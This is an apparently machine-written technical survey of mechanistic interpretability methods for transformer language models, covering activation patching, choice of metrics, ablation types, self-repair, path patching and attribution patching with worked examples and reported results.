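In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much these results depended on the noise. They built 145 pairs of real prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used each pair in both directions. They then patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, corrupting the input with either noise or the other subject.

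Patching windows of five layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise, but a barely visible one with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise. Part of this gap may arise because noise removes more information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with a temple in Kyoto preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in a city. Heavy noise can erase that too, which leaves more for a patch to restore.

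Token replacement sometimes gives sharper peaks than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it concentrated the effects up to four times more strongly, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, but a peak seen with only one kind of corruption is weaker evidence for a special site than it appears.

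Meng and colleagues checked that their traces held up under other kinds of noise, including noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings. That check could not show what would happen if the subject were replaced with another real one. Researchers must also choose the noise level, and according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a level slightly below the original can leave the model able to give the right answer.

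### Off-distribution activations

An input or activation is off-distribution if it is unlike any that occurred in training. Embeddings with large random noise added do not occur in training, so the model's components may not process them normally. If so, a patching map made with noise partly describes a malfunctioning model.

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in the indirect object task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads showed a similar pattern with the roles of the two names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, attention to the correct name fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 that went to the other name.

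The noise also made the computation harder to repair. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought recovery to 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. One duplicate token head in the first layer, which reads the noisy embedding directly, appeared to harm the answer under noise, although it helps in ordinary runs. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model, but they recommend token replacement wherever a suitable alternative token exists.

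Token replacement makes both prompts natural, but the patched run can still contain a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. If a researcher restores one head's clean output, later layers receive a signal for "Mary" from that head while the rest of the network still processes the corrupted sentence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far intervened activations lie from natural ones for three other common methods:

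- shifting activations along an average difference between two conditions;
- replacing them with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features;
- swapping a learned subspace of the activations.

In all three cases, the distance exceeded that between two sets of natural activations, even where the interventions changed behaviour as intended.

Because such a distance can be harmless, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which the harmful interventions are known and uses them to score detection methods. It also cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This is another reason to prefer prompts that differ as little as the question allows. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score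 other models' answers, has a divergence-aware patching tool and advises users to consult it when they set a component's output to zero.

### Windows of layers

Restoring several layers together also changes the map. In causal tracing, a window centred on layer 15 restores the MLPs on both sides of it too, so a peak at layer 15 reflects the effect of the whole window. Zhang and Nanda compared each window's effect with the sum of the effects from restoring its layers one at a time. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original work, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

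The excess can arise in two ways. When a researcher restores only one MLP, the next one still reads a mostly corrupted vector and adds a corrupted output. Restoring a window of MLPs replaces that output too. Several MLPs may also need to act together before the answer changes. In that case, the window reveals a real joint computation but doesn't show that any one layer in it is special. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are too small to see.

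### Choosing a metric

The researcher also has to choose how to measure a change in the output. The table lists the usual metrics for the Colosseum prompt, with "Paris" as the wrong answer.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | Rises when a patch merely weakens "Paris" |
| Log-probability | Logarithm of the probability of "Rome" | Hardly changes once "Rome" is the clear favourite |
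| Probability | Probability of "Rome" | Exaggerates some changes and hides others |
| Accuracy | Whether "Rome" ranks first | Ignores changes that don't alter the ranking |
| KL divergence | How far the whole output distribution is from the clean one | Counts changes unrelated to the question |

Zhang and Nanda (2023) prefer logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Logit difference is also close to linear in what components add to the residual stream. For example, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in the indirect object task, whatever the other heads do.

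Equal rises in logit difference can change probability by very different amounts. Suppose the model can choose only "Rome" or "Paris". If a patch raises the logit difference from −1 to 1, the probability of "Rome" goes from 27% to 73%. A rise from −6 to −4 takes it only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Log-probability changes substantially in the second case, but it flattens when the logit difference is high, so a rise from 5 to 8 adds less than 0.01. With a full vocabulary, log-probability also can't distinguish a patch that favours "Rome" from one that makes every city more likely.

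These differences can change where a computation appears to happen. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped near layer 15, while its probability jumped near layer 17, where a modest rise in logit difference was enough to produce the change. Accuracy and rank are more useful for a final check that a proposed circuit can do the task than for finding components with small effects.

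Causal tracing is sensitive to this choice too. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP patches over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. When they corrupted the input by token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference. The last token's special role is therefore much clearer with probability, the metric Meng and colleagues used, than with logit difference, which is now generally preferred.

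Measuring probability can also hide components that hurt the answer. In the indirect object task with token replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below 0, no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda flagged a head if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027, so a harmful head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to be flagged. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022 and was missed. Logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both. When the input was corrupted with noise instead, the right name had a probability of 0.13, and both metrics detected both heads.

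A metric can also distort results by dividing by a small number. An earlier metric for GPT-J's arithmetic divided the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. With token replacement, this denominator was often tiny, so modest differences between layers showed up as extremely sharp peaks.

KL divergence compares the full distributions over next tokens $t$:

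$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is 0 only when the circuit's output distribution matches the clean one, so it penalises a circuit that overshoots. Suppose two helpful heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a harmful head subtracts 2, for a total of 2. A circuit with both helpful heads but without the harmful one would give 4, which is a recovery of 2 when measured by logit difference (4 divided by 2). KL divergence would be above 0 because the output differs from the clean one. But a circuit with only one helpful head would give the correct total of 2, so logit difference would not reveal the error, and KL divergence might not either.

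### When a patch only damages the model

Logit difference has its own flaw in denoising. It can rise even when a patch restores nothing, because the corrupted run starts with a higher logit for the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. A patch that disrupts the computation and makes all tokens equally likely raises the difference from −1 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.25, although the patch has restored no information about the Colosseum and the probability of "Rome" has dropped sharply. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the right answer's logit or log-probability.

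Thavarasa and Sukumar built a similar safeguard, a label-mass gate, into their count of flipped answers. They counted a flip only if the two possible answer words together had a probability of at least 0.30 after the patch. They tested the gate by inserting random vectors as long as real activations, and only about 2% of these insertions counted as flips. The rate was about 4% for activations copied from an unrelated prompt, which are natural but carry no relevant difference. They fixed the threshold before running the main experiments, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results. However, the gate catches only severe damage. A patch that cuts the two words' combined probability from 0.98 to 0.50 still passes.

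### Recovery at or above 1 in every layer

Some scores suggest an error in the experiment. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended right and wrong answers to 300 questions. In three models, Marín copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured recovery of the right answer's logit. Average recovery was about zero in LLaMA-2 13B, small and erratic in Mistral 7B, and about 1 or higher at every layer in StableLM-2 1.6B, where it averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

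Marín traced the StableLM result to misaligned layers. The software stores this model's layers under a different name, and the code did not match the saved activations to the layers that received them. Each patch inserted a nearly finished result, even at the start of the network. Marín excluded the model and released code that saves and inserts activations at the same point.

The paper is too strict in arguing that a valid patch can't restore the answer at the first layer and that recovery can't exceed 1. Recovery can exceed 1 if a patch restores helpful components and leaves harmful ones corrupted. And if two runs differ only at their final token, replacing that token's vector gives a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, including the first, because the vectors at all earlier positions already match. In that design, an average of either 1.38 or near 0 is a warning sign.

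The paper describes each answer as a single appended token. If so, the other two models' low recoveries would also indicate an invalid patch. However, the paper's sample answers are whole sentences, and with those a patch at one position could fail to restore much. Until it is clear which kind of answer was used, the experiment is weak evidence that no single layer accounts for the difference between right and wrong answers.

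### Other wordings of the same task

Even with a valid patch and a suitable metric, the result may hold only for the wording tested. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. They used a fast approximation to patching to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples built from several sentence templates. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

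The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect object task, in a year-completion task, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. If a head matters for only one group of templates, its average score over all templates doesn't accurately describe its importance in either group.

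Patching scores can vary widely between inputs even without the approximation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found this when they computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, one input at a time. In broader tests that also included two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the data, paraphrased prompts, changed the strength of the noise, and replaced corrupted activations with averages. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

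Part of this instability comes from using a cutoff to turn scores into a list. A connection just above the cutoff in one sample can fall below it in the next, even if its effect hardly changes. Coarser findings, such as which layer matters, can be steadier. Thavarasa and Sukumar translated their rule into six languages and tested it in three models. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they found a middle layer that carried the outcome of the test and met a criterion they had set in advance. In Gemma-3-4B, that layer was 21 or 22 in every language.

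## Ablation: taking a component out

To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model performs. Unlike activation patching, ablation doesn't need a matched second prompt.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time. Most of these ablations made little difference. That could mean that most heads do little, or that removing them one at a time is a poor way to find out what they do.

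### What to put in the component's place

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of inputs | How much does the model rely on the way this output varies between inputs? |
| Resample | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | What happens if the component responds to the wrong input? |
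| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal | How well can the model do without this component's information about the input? |

Setting a component's output to zero is often not neutral. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may have learned to depend on that vector, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information specific to the input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small, perhaps for this reason, and used mean ablation instead.

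A mean keeps whatever is constant across the inputs averaged. Every indirect object sentence repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would preserve the signal that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

Resample ablation uses only values that the component produces, but each one brings in content from another input. Suppose a researcher replaces a name mover's output on the "Mary and John" sentence with its output on a sentence about Alice. The replacement deletes the information that the answer is "Mary", which is the loss the researcher wants to measure, but it also inserts the information that the answer is "Alice". The inserted information conflicts with the rest of the residual stream and can push later layers off-distribution.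 Li and Janson (2024) explain this problem in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and call the extra damage spoofing.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, they look for the least harmful constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

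No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. Resampling amounts to picking a random constant for each input, and the average damage from random constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. All these methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

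Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss with resampling, and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage from the usual methods came from the replacement value.

The choice of method can also change how whole circuits compare. When Li and Janson used mean, resample or matched-prompt replacements for everything outside the circuit, a search algorithm found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

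Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance because its constant is fitted to the task and can supply anything that helps on every prompt. For example, if a head always prepares later layers to output a name, the constant can do the same, and the head will look unimportant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that researchers usually don't control how strong an ablation is. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 after a true statement and 3 after a false version of it (invented numbers). The midpoint, 4, signals neither answer. Zero is on the "false" side, four times as far from the midpoint as 3 is, so zeroing the neuron sends later layers an exaggerated "false" signal whichever statement the model has read. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over balanced data, which would be near 4, would come much closer to removing the signal.

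### Removing a head before the output projection

In GPT-2 small, a layer's joined head outputs have 768 entries, 64 for each head. To zero head $h$, a researcher must overwrite its 64 entries before $W_O$ mixes the heads together. The attention output then becomes

$$\sum_{k \neq h} z^k W_O^k$$

The result of multiplying by $W_O$ also has 768 entries, so it is easy to overwrite 64 of those by mistake, and the code looks almost the same and gives no error. But each of these entries is a sum over all 12 heads, so the edit removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head $h$'s contribution in place.

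Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. The model received four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to output the fourth. Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, using both placements, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The wrong placement produced a ranking of heads that was close to useless. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the right placement, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

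The rest of the study used the correct placement and tested what a researcher can conclude from it. Accuracy was a poor measure of an ablation's effect. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. On simple addition problems, accuracy was already 0.0% and could not fall. Log-probability could still fall on both tasks.

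Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts, then measured them again on 100 others to reduce the risk of selecting heads by chance. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

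That p-value shows only that some heads reliably matter more than others for this task, not that they do anything specific to copying. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), and the top five heads in such a stable ranking will beat nearly any other five.

Huang tested whether the heads were specific to copying by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Four of the five heads chosen in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, whose output feeds all later layers, so the model may need them for most tasks. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats against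 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001).

### Self-repair

Even a correctly placed ablation can understate what a head does, because later components may respond to the change. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, later heads add 1.4 more than they did before, which restores 70% of the loss. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the head appears to contribute 0.6. The 2 logits are the head's direct effect, and the difference is self-repair:

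$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.6 - (-2) = 1.4$$

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in the indirect object task. When they ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. In normal runs, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two favour the subject, "John".

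Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they ablated the three name movers, the backup heads' direct effect on the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then repeated the ablation while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response had been supporting the answer.

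*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

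Self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor.

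### Possible causes

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and also shows self-repair. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may contribute in GPT-2.

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a factor $S$ that grows with the vector's length. A head that supports the answer often points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector. Ablating it shortens the vector and lowers the factor to $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

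$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then removes 0.51 logits, but the rescaling adds back 0.30. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, rescaling offsets an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they capped the value for each token at 100%. Zero ablation tends to change the vector's length most, which is another reason to avoid it.

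Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in late MLPs that subtract part of what earlier heads add. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a neuron that depends on the head subtracts 1.4. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.6, as in the earlier example. But here no other component replaces the head's output. The head's net contribution was 0.6, and the ablation measured it correctly.

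Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They shifted these neurons in steps from their normal values to those for the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

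The later components mostly responded in proportion to the shift, rather than doing nothing at first and then switching on like an emergency backup. Of the 81 neurons and other small units tested, 68 responded clearly, and 52 of them contributed more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Seven of the ten testable heads in the indirect object task also responded this way.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested, but it comes mainly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their weights are linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the figure of 52 out of 81 is not an estimate for whole models.

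Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation, that each layer corrects the remaining errors in a draft prediction held in the residual stream. If a name mover failed to copy "Mary", a later head that can copy names would do so. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, they saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

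### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. On the indirect object task, they zeroed heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect in each model. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

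| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss and slightly more, while the two largest recovered about a third of it. Part of the reason is that the smaller models have stronger suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to output. Once the retrieval heads are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit by less. In a normal run, they lower it by 1.1 in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

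Backup heads still matter in the 12B model. When Gupta and colleagues held a selected group of them at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. They also found that repair declined with model size in another model family, OPT.

The 70% figure for Chinchilla 7B does not contradict these results, because it comes from ablating whole layers in a different task. Today's leading models may well behave differently from the models tested, so it is too early to assume that self-repair becomes negligible with scale.

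### When an ablation has no effect

A component can do important work even if ablating it changes nothing. Besides self-repair, common reasons are redundancy, as in the OR circuits that noising misses, and that many heads may share the work. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied such cases in models that process both images and text, focusing on heads that favour the model's prior knowledge over what the image shows. It reports that in Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 of these heads together changed some answers, but for 85.5% of those answers no single head's ablation was enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even when ablating a single head did not change the answer, it still shifted the logits.

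The effect of ablation on copying repeated text varies similarly across models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads with the clearest induction pattern removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from repetition.

Testing heads one at a time may never reveal a backup head. Gong and colleagues prove that a head that acts only when another fails can look exactly like a useless head in measurements on the intact model. They therefore ablate the known heads first, then rank the others by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. In the indirect object task, this method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

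A head may also matter on inputs that the researcher hasn't tested. For example, the backup name movers contribute little to the indirect object task in a normal run, but Rushing and Nanda observed some of them copying names in more general text.

Finally, the ablation may not have changed anything inside the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) checks for this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Ablating all 18 heads in one layer did not change the model's score at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. The researchers confirmed that their interventions had altered the model's internal activations, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the result. They attribute it to redundancy, but it could also mean that the score is insensitive to what the heads compute.

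### Controls for a positive result

A drop in performance also needs checking, because removing almost any active part of a network can do some damage. The drop should recur on prompts the researcher did not use to choose the component, and it should be larger than the drop from ablating comparable components. A claim that the component is specific to one task also needs a comparison with an unrelated task, which Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small failed.

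Ablating random heads from the same layers is a reasonable comparison, but it often does much less damage than ablating the heads under study. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to test whether the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task, and overall change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead, their method ranked a known backup above another head only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The backup heads' response therefore depended on which heads were ablated, not just on how much damage the ablation did.

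As another control, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from a vision model with changing the activations at the same position by the same amount, but in ways unrelated to what the block computed. There too, later compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than the size of the change.

A matched control is impossible when the ablated group is too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads for a matched control. The ablation removed 108.5% of the gain from repetition but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. A model with that much general damage would probably fail at most tasks, so its failure to copy is poor evidence that these heads specialise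 in copying.

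## Tracing paths and scanning large models

Patching a component can change everything downstream of it, so the result combines the effects of all the routes from that component to the output. Path patching measures one route at a time. This multiplies the number of experiments, and in a large model even patching each component once can take too much compute. Researchers therefore estimate most effects and measure only a few exactly.

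### Path patching

To trace a path in the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues chose a sender and a receiver, such as an S-inhibition head and the query of a name mover. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted run. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the query that the receiver would now compute.
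3. Run the original prompt a last time, replace only the receiver's query with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference is the effect of this path.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every path from sender to receiver that runs through a third head. A "direct" effect in this sense can still pass through MLPs. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the researcher chooses the final residual stream as the receiver.

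Suppose that patching head A lowers the logit difference by 3, and that a later component B reads from A. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements that would fit this result. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A also affects the output directly, and B strengthens A's signal. Ordinary patching shows that A and B matter in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them. The logit difference stays the same under mediation, but under amplification it might fall by 1, with the other 2 points of the drop coming through B.

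A later component can also counteract an earlier one, as when neurons subtract part of what an earlier head adds. Ordinary patching measures only the head's net effect, while path patching measures what the head adds and what the neurons subtract separately.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Written out in full, its output contains the input four times, once for each path:

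$$G = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If all four copies hold the same input, this is the ordinary network. Changing only $x_3$ to the corrupted input tests the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ without changing the direct effect of $f_0$.

A researcher can use this notation to test a whole explanation by corrupting every path outside it. If the explanation is complete, the output should not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position, and the induction head attends to positions where that information matches the current token. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the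 two induction heads. Adding paths that carry information from several recent tokens, and paths that let one head repeat words only because they had appeared before, raised the figure to 73.5%.

Even a score of 100% would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If several identical heads determined the output by majority vote, any majority of them would pass the test, so the explanation could leave out the rest.

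### The cost of testing everything

An exhaustive sweep takes one forward pass per component for every pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, since each neuron counts once per position. Even at ten passes a second, one pair of prompts would take more than eight years. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, counting the inputs to each head's query, key and value separately.

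Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces these runs with an estimate. Write $a$ for an activation in the unpatched run, $\delta$ for the change a patch would make to it, and $M$ for the output measure, such as the logit difference. The true effect is $\Delta$, and the estimate is $\hat{\Delta}$:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the output measure changes when the activation first begins to change. Multiplying it by $\delta$ assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole change. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give $\delta$ for every activation, and one backward pass through the unpatched run gives every gradient. Nanda estimates that testing every head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 patched runs, and that attribution patching is about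 30,000 times faster.

The approximation tends to work for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and to fail for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change. Nanda proposed using it for exploration and checking the top results with exact patches. These checks rule out components that only seemed important, but they miss any important component that the approximation ranked near the bottom.

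### How the estimate fails

Attention can produce such misses. If only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function of its score, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a patch moves $s$ from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 5, with a gradient of 0.0066, so attribution patching predicts a change of only −0.066, about a fifteenth of the actual change.

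The estimate can also be too large. From 0 to 5, the weight rises by 0.49, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 1.25, which is impossible for a weight that can't exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found many missed queries and keys of this kind in Pythia-12B. They also found misses that occur when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 2 to the output directly and removes 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it becomes −1.98, and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

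The improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after, which adds less compute than two forward passes. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

### Second-order correction

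Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the error of attribution patching in general:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, which says how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch's size. The quadratic term takes one extra backward pass to compute, and adding it to $\hat{\Delta}$ gives a corrected estimate. Comparing its size with the original estimate gives a reliability score:

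$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the sigmoid example, the quadratic term is −0.328 and the score is 4.9, so the estimate is clearly suspect. The correction moves it from −0.066 to −0.394, still far from the true value of −0.987, because the patch is too large for a single step. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.994.

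$H$ covers the whole network after the patched activation. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. AtP\*'s softmax repair has a similar limit, since it covers only the step right after a query or key.

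The table shows the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

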